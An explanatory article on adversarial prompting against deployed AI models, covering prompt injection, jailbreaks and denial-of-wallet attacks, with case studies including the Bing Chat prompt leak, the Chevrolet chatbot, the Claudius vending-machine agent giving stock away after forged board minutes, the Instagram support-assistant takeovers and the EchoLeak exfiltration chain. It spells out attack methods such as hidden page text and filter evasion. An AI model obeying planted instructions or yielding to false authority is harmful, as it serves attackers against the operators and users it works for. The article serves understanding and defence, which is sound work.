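# Adversarial prompting: inputs crafted to waste an AI system's resources or alter its outputs

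## What adversarial prompting is and why it works

Adversarial prompting is deliberately crafting input to a deployed AI model so that the model gives an answer its operator or user did not want, or uses far more computation than the task needs. The operator is whoever builds a service on the model, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot, and the user is whoever talks to that service. Examples include a customer talking the shop's chatbot into promising a discount, a stranger hiding a sentence on a web page to steer any AI system that summarises the page, and someone sending the chatbot puzzles all night to run up the shop's bill.

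Adversarial prompting is part of adversarial machine learning, a field older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, describes well-known cases from computer vision in which altered images made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or made security systems misidentify people wearing glasses. Attackers typically found those alterations by numerical search, but ordinary sentences can be enough to attack a language model, so people with no technical training can do it too.

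Attackers use some of these inputs to alter the output, for example to get a false summary, a leaked document, a forbidden answer or an unauthorised action. In resource-exhaustion attacks, they try to use up computation, memory, time or money, and may not care what the answer contains.

An attacker can type the input, plant it in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf, or send requests in bulk. Typed instructions meant to divert a model from its operator's task are called direct prompt injection, and instructions planted in a web page, paper or email are called indirect prompt injection. Someone who types an attack is the system's user, so the victim is usually the operator. With planted text, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the harm often falls on the user, who may only have asked for a summary. Planted text doesn't have to contain instructions, since a false statement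 in a retrieved page can also spoil an answer. When an attacker sends requests in bulk, the damage comes from their number, and each request may look ordinary.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. When a user sends a message, the operator's software assembles a context, which is everything the model reads for that request. The context usually starts with the operator's instructions (the system prompt), followed by the conversation so far, the new message and, in many services, documents the software fetched because they looked relevant. The software turns all of this into one sequence of tokens. The model computes which token is likely to come next based on the whole sequence, and the software uses the result to choose a token and append it. This repeats until an end marker appears or the answer reaches a length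 limit.

Nothing in that calculation separates the row into instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this, and they compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites. If a site pastes a visitor's form input directly into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of command language and make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the site sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database never interprets the text as a command.

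According to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by the software vendor Respan, the 2026 entry on prompt injection from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, concedes that language models have no clean equivalent to a parameterised query. When a database uses a parameterised query, its software has no way to run a user's input as a command. Developers of language models do mark where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins, and they train models to give the operator's instructions more weight. But this training only makes a model more likely to follow the operator's instructions, and an unusual input can overcome it.

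Adversarial prompting is hard to prevent partly because people sometimes want a model to use the instructions in a text they give it. Someone who asks for help following a recipe wants the recipe's instructions to shape the answer, while someone who asks for a summary of a suspicious email doesn't want the email's instructions to influence the model. Both inputs can have the same form, a request followed by a text full of instructions, and the difference is in what the person meant. Stripping every instruction out of retrieved material would make the model useless for the recipe.

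The problem grows with agents, which are models that act through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor, over several steps. At each step the surrounding software carries out the tool call in the model's output and adds the result to the context for the next step. Any web page or email that comes back this way is outside text that may carry an instruction. A diverted agent can also do more harm than a diverted chatbot, because it may forward private mail or run someone else's code. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the harm can continue after the session ends. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the current OWASP list, warns that an injection written to persistent memory taints every later interaction that draws on it.

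### What a request costs

Resource-exhaustion attacks work because the input influences how much computation a language model does. A web server that returns a stored page does about the same work for every visitor, but a language model runs its calculation once for each token it generates, and the number of tokens isn't fixed in advance. A question with a one-word answer may need a handful of tokens, while a request of the same length for a full translation of a long document may need tens of thousands.

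Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, text that a model generates while working towards an answer. Providers usually bill for these tokens but often do not show them to the user. A short answer can therefore require a long and expensive calculation, which someone monitoring only answer length would miss.

Providers usually charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. The cost of one request is then

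cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens),

where the output tokens include any reasoning. Take invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A customer's question that fills a context of 1,000 tokens and draws an answer of 500 costs $0.002 + $0.005, or $0.007. Suppose an attacker adds 50 tokens of text that provoke 20,000 reasoning tokens, while the visible answer stays at 500. The input now costs $0.0021 and the output $0.205, about $0.207 altogether. The input grew by 5% and the bill grew roughly thirtyfold. Ten thousand such requests would cost the operator about $2,070 instead of $70.

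When an agent is involved, the input term grows too, because the context at each step includes the results of earlier steps. An agent that starts with 1,000 tokens and gains 500 at every step reads 32,500 input tokens over ten steps and 115,000 over twenty, more than three times as many. Some providers charge less for text the model has already processed, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of steps. An input that keeps an agent looping therefore adds more cost than the number of extra steps would suggest.

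The person who writes an input often doesn't pay for processing it. The operator pays the provider by the token, while the user may pay a flat subscription or nothing, and someone who plants text for the model to read has no part in the transaction. Invicti reports that OWASP rewrote its entry on resource consumption around this asymmetry in 2026, because an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at negligible cost. An attack that runs up the victim's usage bill rather than causing an outage is called a denial of wallet. Operators who run a model on their own hardware get no such bill, but the attack ties up their machines and makes other users wait.

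Vassilev and colleagues note that even a brief planted prompt can make a model do a time-consuming task before it answers, for instance by asking for looping behaviour. The OverThink attack places harmless but laborious problems, called decoy tasks, in a model's context to lengthen its reasoning.

### The classifications in use

Three bodies supply most of the vocabulary. They cut the subject in different places, because each wrote for a different purpose.

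NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks on generative AI by the property the attacker wants to break. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that serves the attacker. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely access to the system. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, and in misuse enablement, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. Prompts that violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse normally do so through an output or action that the operator or user did not want, so all three fall under altering the output. Availability breakdowns cover most resource exhaustion.

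Availability attacks don't always waste resources. One example is a planted prompt that tells a model it may not use its search function. Another makes the model replace ordinary letters with lookalike characters, so that later software calls fail. Either could disable a service by altering the model's output, without using any extra computation.

The same taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Direct injection requires query access, which lets the attacker type to the model, while indirect injection requires resource control, which lets the attacker change a document or page that the model will read. The examples of availability attacks just mentioned all use indirect injection. The taxonomy lists misuse, privacy and integrity as the typical goals of direct prompting, although its diagram also puts direct prompting under availability. It has little coverage of users who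 type questions that take an enormous amount of computation to answer.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *LLM Prompt Injection*, technique AML.T0051, covers malicious prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways. It separates direct from indirect injection, and adds a triggered variant that a user's action or a system event sets off. It also describes injection as a possible first step in a longer attack, which is useful to defenders because the harm may come several steps after the injected prompt.

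OWASP's lists describe weaknesses in applications and are written for the people who build them. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, even if the user sent it innocently. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled computation. Its examples include floods of inputs, queries designed to be unusually demanding, and denial of wallet. In the new edition, published on 4 August 2026, prompt injection stayed first and unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, so what older documents call LLM10 is now LLM06.

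Prompt injection's first place is good evidence that practitioners worry about it, but the ranks don't measure how often each risk occurs. Invicti reports that OWASP based a quarter of the 2026 ranking on incidents from public vulnerability databases and three quarters on a vote of practitioners. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident record alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injection seldom did serious harm, or if databases built to record flaws in software products were a poor place to look for it.

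Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched OWASP's 2025 categories to the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's long-running list of software flaws. They matched unbounded consumption only to established entries, CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption) and CWE-834 (excessive iteration). They matched prompt injection to related older weaknesses such as SQL injection, but also to CWE-1427, which is specific to language-model prompts. The matching is their own judgement, but it fits how the attacks work. Attackers have long exhausted servers, and language models are a new target that is expensive to run. Prompt injection has no exact precedent because it relies on instructions and data sharing one channel of natural language.

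### Where the definition stops

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round the restrictions on what a model may produce. It counts as adversarial prompting because someone crafts it, a deployed model reads it, and the operator does not want the result. Whether it is also prompt injection depends on the definition, and sources disagree. An earlier OWASP text, *LLM01*, used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. By 2025 OWASP called it one form of injection, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* says the two are different techniques. Vassilev and colleagues offer the most workable scheme. They use "direct prompting attack" for the broad class and "direct injection" for the attacks within it where the user's instructions compete with more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. A model with no operator's instructions can still be open to a jailbreak, because its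 developer trained it to refuse some requests, even though there is no operator's task to divert it from.

A lawyer might paste in 400 pages of contracts and ask for a comparison of every clause. The request may use more computing resources than many attacks, but it isn't adversarial because the lawyer needs the work done. The definition depends on intent here, which is its weakest point, since a server receives only the tokens. OWASP's consumption category avoids this problem by describing a fault in the application that exists whatever the user's intent. That is useful to an engineer deciding how much work any one user may request, but less useful in an account of attacks, because it would count the lawyer as an attacker.

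Flooding a company's internet connection with junk traffic can make a chatbot unavailable for hours, but it isn't adversarial prompting, because no model processes the traffic and the attack would work equally well against a website without one. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. Submitting a hundred thousand valid questions for the model to process is adversarial prompting, because the harm comes from the model's own computation.

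Mass querying to copy a model is the hardest case to classify. A competitor may send millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. OWASP classifies this as unbounded consumption because it depends on the same lack of limits, while Vassilev and colleagues treat model extraction as a privacy issue. They cite work in which researchers used crafted queries to recover details of the internal structure of commercial language models, including one of their layers. Yet in ordinary copying, the operator would gladly give each answer to any customer, and the copier has a use for every token. The operator objects to how the collected answers are used later. Copying therefore falls outside adversarial prompting, except for any query written to extract material the model is supposed to withhold. The volume of queries can still strain the servers, and limits on bulk requests affect both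 copiers and attackers.

Poisoning training data isn't adversarial prompting either, because the attacker acts before the model is deployed, but two related attacks do qualify. In the first, an attacker poisons the data so that the finished model drops its restrictions whenever a certain phrase appears. Although the poisoning happens during training, typing the phrase later is adversarial prompting because it is an input to a deployed model. In the second, an attacker adds a document to the collection that a deployed model searches for its answers. Security researchers call this poisoning too, though the model's parameters never change, and Vassilev and colleagues class it with indirect prompt injection. Hidden text on a web page is therefore poisoned training data if a developer scrapes the page into a training set, but a prompt if a deployed model retrieves the page to answer a question.

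## Typed inputs that talk a chatbot out of its task

A user can divert a deployed assistant from its task through conversation alone. People have done this by claiming to be a manager, announcing a new rule, producing a false document, and placing an order that no sensible business would accept. The model cannot check such claims unless the operator has connected it to a source such as a staff list or an account database.

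The harm depends on what happens to the model's text afterwards. If a shop's chatbot promises a discount and the promise only appears on the customer's screen, the operator has to apologise for a misleading output. If the checkout software applies the discount, the promise has led to a consequential action, one that moves money, goods or data. The best-known cases from 2023 were misleading outputs. Operators have since connected models to prices, stock orders and user accounts, and some later cases involved real losses.

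### Two cases from 2023

Microsoft announced its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023 and gave a limited group of testers access. A day later, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to disclose its instructions. He told it to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was at the top of the document. Neowin (2023) reported that the assistant said it could not ignore its instructions but then reproduced them. Willison (2023) quoted one rule that told the model to decline any request for its rules because they were confidential. But that rule was only a sentence in the model's context, and in this case the model followed Liu's request instead.

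Some observers suspected that the model had made the rules up. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained them by a different method, posing as a developer, which WinBuzzer (2023) took as a sign that they were real. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the rules were real, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). By then the company had apparently blocked the method. The leaked text listed rules for the assistant's behaviour, so Microsoft was embarrassed but no customer lost anything.

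In December 2023, users manipulated a chatbot that the vendor Fullpath had built on ChatGPT for the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. A user named Chris Bakke told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot agreed in the words he had supplied. GM Authority's account of the exchange is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The Decoder reported that another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership, told the chatbot what deal to offer, and got the price of a used Chevrolet Trax lowered from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a weekend at a resort.

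Business Insider noted that the one-dollar offer was not legally binding, and Fullpath soon shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site. According to Futurism, Fullpath's chief executive told reporters that most people who tried to divert the chatbot had failed. The claim is hard to check because he was describing his own company's logs, but it is plausible, since people seldom post screenshots of failed attempts.

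Vendors can quickly block a publicised method. About a day after the story broke, the car magazine The Autopian found Fullpath's chatbots refusing questions unrelated to cars, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the same one-dollar approach also failed on other dealers' chatbots.

The general method has lasted longer than those particular prompts. Users diverted Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*. In one test, Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. Reddit users said they had bypassed a simple keyword filter and were using the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, as a free general assistant. If so, Amazon lost a little money on their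 computation, whether or not anyone acted on the answers.

Screenshots of chatbots straying from their tasks are weak evidence that it happened. In spring 2026, viral posts claimed that the customer-service chatbots of McDonald's and Chipotle would write code for anyone who asked. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the McDonald's exploit. Chipotle said that someone had faked the screenshot of its chatbot, which it said doesn't use generative AI.

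### An order for 18,000 cups of water

Some inputs involve no false claim. In August 2025, the press reported on a clip of a Taco Bell drive-through customer asking the automated voice system for 18,000 cups of water. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* says he "seemingly crashed the system". Ha (2025), in *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI*, explained the order as a way to get past the AI and reach a human server. BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* says the system never rang up the order because an employee took over. The three accounts are compatible, and if Ha is right about the motive, the customer succeeded in reaching a human server.

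The case shows why even a fluent model needs a separate check on its orders. "Eighteen thousand waters" is a well-formed order, with a menu item and a quantity. A person at the window would know it was a joke, but ordering software will treat 18,000 like any other number unless a programmer has set a maximum. Such a limit takes very little code, and it works whatever the customer says and however the model interprets it.

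Taco Bell then had the system in more than 500 restaurants, and its chief digital and technology officer, Dane Mathews, said the company was having an "active conversation" about when to use it. Small (2026) reports in *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* that the company has since expanded its voice AI to take orders at more than 900 restaurants, with more than 1,500 planned by the end of the year. Omilia, which supplies the software and has an interest in promoting it, says those restaurants get no more customer complaints than the rest.

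Employees still step in often. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* cites a 2026 survey in which mystery shoppers visited Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. The AI completed 40% of the orders they observed without an employee, double the previous year's rate. In the other 60%, then, an employee had a chance to catch an absurd order. If the systems keep improving, employees will handle fewer orders and have fewer chances to catch absurd ones.

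### The newspaper's vending machine

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs installed a small shop selling real goods in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, run by an AI agent they called Claudius. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how Claudius started with a balance of $1,000, chose the stock, set the prices and haggled with staff over the workplace chat system. Its prices went straight to the touch screen where customers paid. The goods were kept in a cabinet and a fridge without locks or sensors.

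The first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was strict at first and refused to order a PlayStation 5. Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists into the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a two-hour giveaway. Her colleague Rob Barry made the giveaway permanent by citing an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanding that Claudius stop charging. Every price on the screen then dropped to zero.

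Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the console, and reported the loss in its headline as hundreds of dollars. In this first version a human had to approve each purchase, so someone presumably approved the console. An approval step protects money only if the approver wants to protect it, and here everyone was enjoying the experiment.

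For the second version, Anthropic switched to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a supervising "chief executive" agent named Seymour Cash. For a while, Claudius turned down price cuts and odd requests. Long then returned with a PDF that purported to show the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement". She also supplied minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit.

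Claudius first told Seymour, correctly, that the minutes appeared fabricated and were an attempt at fraud, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a real board member. But the two agents kept discussing the minutes until Seymour accepted the board's purported decision, and everything became free again. The system did not require any confirmation from outside the two models before the prices changed.

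Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with instructions and conversation. The experiment also favoured the attackers, because Anthropic had invited the journalists to look for weaknesses and the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. The result is good evidence that persistent people can do this to an agent that controls prices, but it gives little indication of how often customers do it to commercial products.

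Anthropic had run the same kind of shop in its own offices, and its *Project Vend* (2025) reports the effects of the changes there. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so better defences don't explain the whole drop in discounts.

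False claims of authority still worked in those offices. One employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed it and soon announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive. The overseers had to restore Seymour.

Newer models run such a business much better, at least in simulation. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten competing models on Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of running a business over a long period. A high score shows better planning and bookkeeping, but an operator can't infer from it how the model would respond to a group of journalists with forged minutes.

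### Instagram's support assistant

The most damaging of these cases needed very little persuasion. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that in March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including resetting passwords. Meta had promoted the assistant partly as a protection against account theft, according to material that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected.

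On 31 May a video spread on Telegram showing how to use the assistant to steal an Instagram account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker in the video asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, and the assistant sent that address a password reset code. Attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They also took short usernames, which collectors prize, and claimed they could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

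In a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta maintained that the assistant had "functioned as intended" and blamed a separate piece of code. That code should have compared the email address in the request with the one on the account, but it did not. Meta has an interest in describing the failure this way, but its explanation fits the video, in which the attacker overrode no instruction and the assistant did its ordinary job for the wrong person. Checking the addresses correctly would have stopped all the attackers, while a more cautious model might have stopped some of them.

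The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the start of the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number may be lower, since Meta called its count for Nebraska an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password may have been the accounts' rightful owners. The intruders could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta did not know what, if anything, they had looked at.

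Sources conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected people. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attack bypassed it entirely. Meta's letter indicates that it kept intruders out, and the hackers told their followers that the method failed on accounts that used it. Meta's version is more credible because the hackers had no reason to understate what they could do.

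Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the attack, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the owners of affected accounts to verify their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool. The fix therefore limits what the software will do based only on the model's output, without changing how the model behaves.

### When a promise costs money

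A chatbot's promise does not transfer money by itself. The vending machine's payment screen used the prices Claudius set, and Instagram's recovery software acted on the assistant's request. No software was set up to carry out the Chevrolet chatbot's promise, so a loss would have required a salesperson to honour the deal or a court to enforce it.

A small online shop in Britain came closer to a loss in February 2026, if an anonymous Reddit post is true. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reported the owner's account that a customer had talked his chatbot into a 25% discount, then 80%, and had placed an order worth more than £8,000. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti adds, in *Искусственная помощь* (2026), that the customer paid 20% of the price and attached a screenshot of the chat as proof. The owner had left the chatbot to answer customers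 overnight. He read the order before shipping anything, cancelled it and returned the money, and the customer threatened to sue.

Courts can also hold a company liable for what its chatbot says. The usual example is Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada, although Moffatt did not trick the chatbot. According to Vedomosti, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's rules required him to ask for the fare before he paid. A Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded him C$812.02. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented.

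Moffatt relied on the answer in good faith and spent money because of it. Bakke wrote the dealer's promise himself and knew that nobody sells a new Tahoe for a dollar, so it would be hard for him to claim that he had been misled. A modest concession is probably more dangerous for an operator than an absurd one. Any salesperson would stop a one-dollar sale, but a busy one might honour Fraser's $1,333 discount on a used Trax, which is about 7% of the price.

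## Hidden instructions in material that a model reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction where someone else's AI system will read it. Unlike the people who diverted shop chatbots, the attacker doesn't have to talk to the system.

### From planted text to an action

Attackers put hidden instructions in places where they can add text. Some use their own websites, while others post a comment or a job advertisement on someone else's site. To get text into a company's email, they only need an employee's address.

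Most people who plant instructions in a page then hide the text from human readers, who might delete it or stop trusting the page. A browser draws a page from code, and the code can contain words that never appear on the screen. These can be white letters on a white background, letters of zero size, text placed far outside the window, or comments in the code that browsers skip. Instructions can also go in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. Software that prepares a page or a PDF for a language model often keeps the characters but discards their colours and sizes, so white text comes out the same as black text.

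The text has no effect until an AI system fetches it. A user may ask for a summary of the page, or an agent may come across it while searching for something else. A workplace assistant searches the company's own files and emails for passages relevant to an employee's question. It often does this by converting every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and fetching the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. An attacker who wants an email fetched this way has to make it resemble questions that employees are likely to ask.

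The software then adds the fetched text to the model's context, and the model may follow the planted sentence as if it were part of its task. Training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

If the model follows a hidden instruction, the system acts with the victim's permissions. An agent logged in to someone's mailbox can send mail in that person's name, and the mail server will accept it because the login is genuine. The attacker doesn't need a password because the victim has already given the agent access.

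An attack can fail at any of these steps. For most of the planted text that researchers have found, nobody knows which steps succeeded.

### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

Some AI systems review advertisements by reading the advertiser's page and deciding whether to accept the ad. *Fooling AI Agents* (Unit 42, March 2026) describes a page built to influence such a system. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had first reported the page in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text in its code purported to replace the reviewing model's instructions and claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement.

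The page's author made 24 attempts to deliver this message. Some of the text was invisible because of its size, colour or position. Some was in parts of the code that hold data rather than prose. A script assembled another copy after a delay, so that a security scanner that inspected the page immediately would miss it. Other copies were in several languages, or contained lookalike letters that would defeat a filter searching for English phrases.

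The repetition makes sense because AI systems prepare web pages in different ways. Some read the code, while others read the text that remains after a page has loaded or look at a screenshot. An author who doesn't know which system will visit can cover them all with almost no effort, and only one copy has to reach the model. The author also numbered and labelled the methods in the code, which suggests someone working through a list of known tricks.

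Unit 42 presents evidence only of an attempt, although it heads its account "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass". It says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad-checking system, and it doesn't identify a platform that accepted the advertisement. The page still shows that a scammer considered AI reviewers common enough to be worth the effort.

Unit 42 found other pages with hidden text intended to make AI agents spend money. One page instructed an agent to send $5,000 to the page owner's PayPal account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to sign the user up for a paid subscription. Here too, Unit 42 reported what the text was meant to do but gave no evidence that any agent had paid.

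### Research papers that asked for praise

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it asks other researchers to review it, and some reviewers hand the job to a language model. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions for these models in their papers. Its reporters found 17 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white text or a tiny font. Typical ones demanded a positive review or told the model not to mention weaknesses. One told any AI reader to recommend the paper for qualities that included "exceptional novelty", according to the Nikkei report quoted in Schneier (2025), *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

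The Decoder reported that most of the papers came from computer science departments and that their authors worked at 14 universities in eight countries, including Waseda in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Peking University. Lin (2025) repeated the search in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* and found 18 papers. He sorted the instructions into four types, from a one-line demand for praise to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

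The idea was not new. Schneier, a security expert, called it an obvious extension of the hidden instructions that job applicants put in their CVs to fool automated screening. He thought the earliest example might date from early 2023, when the researcher Mark Riedl convinced Bing that he was an expert on time travel. *Publish to Perish* (2025), a study of such attacks on peer review, notes that people on social media and in unpublished work had already discussed hiding prompts in papers.

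The counts of 17 and 18 are probably too low. Lin searched for particular phrases, so he would have missed unusual wordings. On 7 July he also searched Google Scholar and found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. That could mean the practice was rare, but Lin points out that authors could include the prompts during review and delete them before publication.

It is harder to say whether the text worked. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* cites the journal Nature as saying that nobody knew how often AI reviewers followed such instructions. Experiments show that AI reviewers can follow them. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025) summarises a study in which researchers hid text in 26 rejected papers and gave them to four commercial models. Carefully written prompts reliably changed the tone of the reviews, but a blunt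 sentence in white text may work less well than these prompts, which were written for the experiment. The papers came from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that *Publish to Perish* describes as the only venue that discloses rejected papers. Rejected papers suit the experiment because they are likely to have real weaknesses that a manipulated review would leave out.

A professor at KAIST called the hidden instructions unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, but Waseda defended them as a response to reviewers who use AI. The defence has some merit, since hidden text can't influence a reviewer who reads the paper personally. Among publishers, Elsevier prohibits AI in peer review, while Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

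But a demand for praise is a poor way to catch a reviewer who uses AI, because human reviewers write favourable reviews too. An author who only wanted to detect AI could hide a request for an odd but harmless word and look for it in the review. The instructions that Nikkei found would have helped the authors get their papers accepted, and Lin treats them as a new form of research misconduct.

### EchoLeak

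Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and one of them, Ravia, explains it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

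The researchers first had to get the email past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch prompt injections. They phrased the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier didn't flag the email. They also had to make Copilot retrieve it, so they wrote a long email with sections on many everyday workplace subjects. Copilot would then retrieve one of the sections when a user asked an ordinary question about, for example, leave of absence.

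Once Copilot fetched the email, the planted instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and include it in a web address on the attacker's server. A server's owner can see every address a browser requests from it, so the request would deliver the data. In the first version of the attack, the employee had to click a link. Copilot deleted links to outside sites to prevent this kind of theft, but missed links written in a less common notation.

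The researchers then removed the need for a click by making the model produce an image instead of a link, because browsers fetch images automatically. Microsoft allowed the Copilot page to load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses for anyone, so the data could leave through that service. Another instruction stopped Copilot from citing the email in its answer, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

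Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. It worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that made it fetch the email.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an LLM scope violation: text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The classifier checked for suspicious wording, and the other protections checked for outside addresses. None of them dealt with the fault directly, and the researchers found a way past each one.

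Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an application of this kind that adversaries could use as a weapon. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and traces them all to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the basic method was old but the researchers had made it work without the user clicking anything and against several protections at once. Aim Security also sold protection against such attacks, which gave it a reason to stress how new this one was.

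Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both rated the potential loss of confidential data as high. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it also judged that the damage could reach beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data.

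Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft said that no one had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none". The timeline in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, is consistent with this. All three accounts probably depend on Microsoft's own records, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Running Copilot on its own servers also let Microsoft fix the flaw without any action by its customers.

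### How much planted text is on the web

Two groups, Google (2026) and Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026), have searched the public web for planted instructions on a large scale. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each.

Khodayari and colleagues examined about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, across only 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

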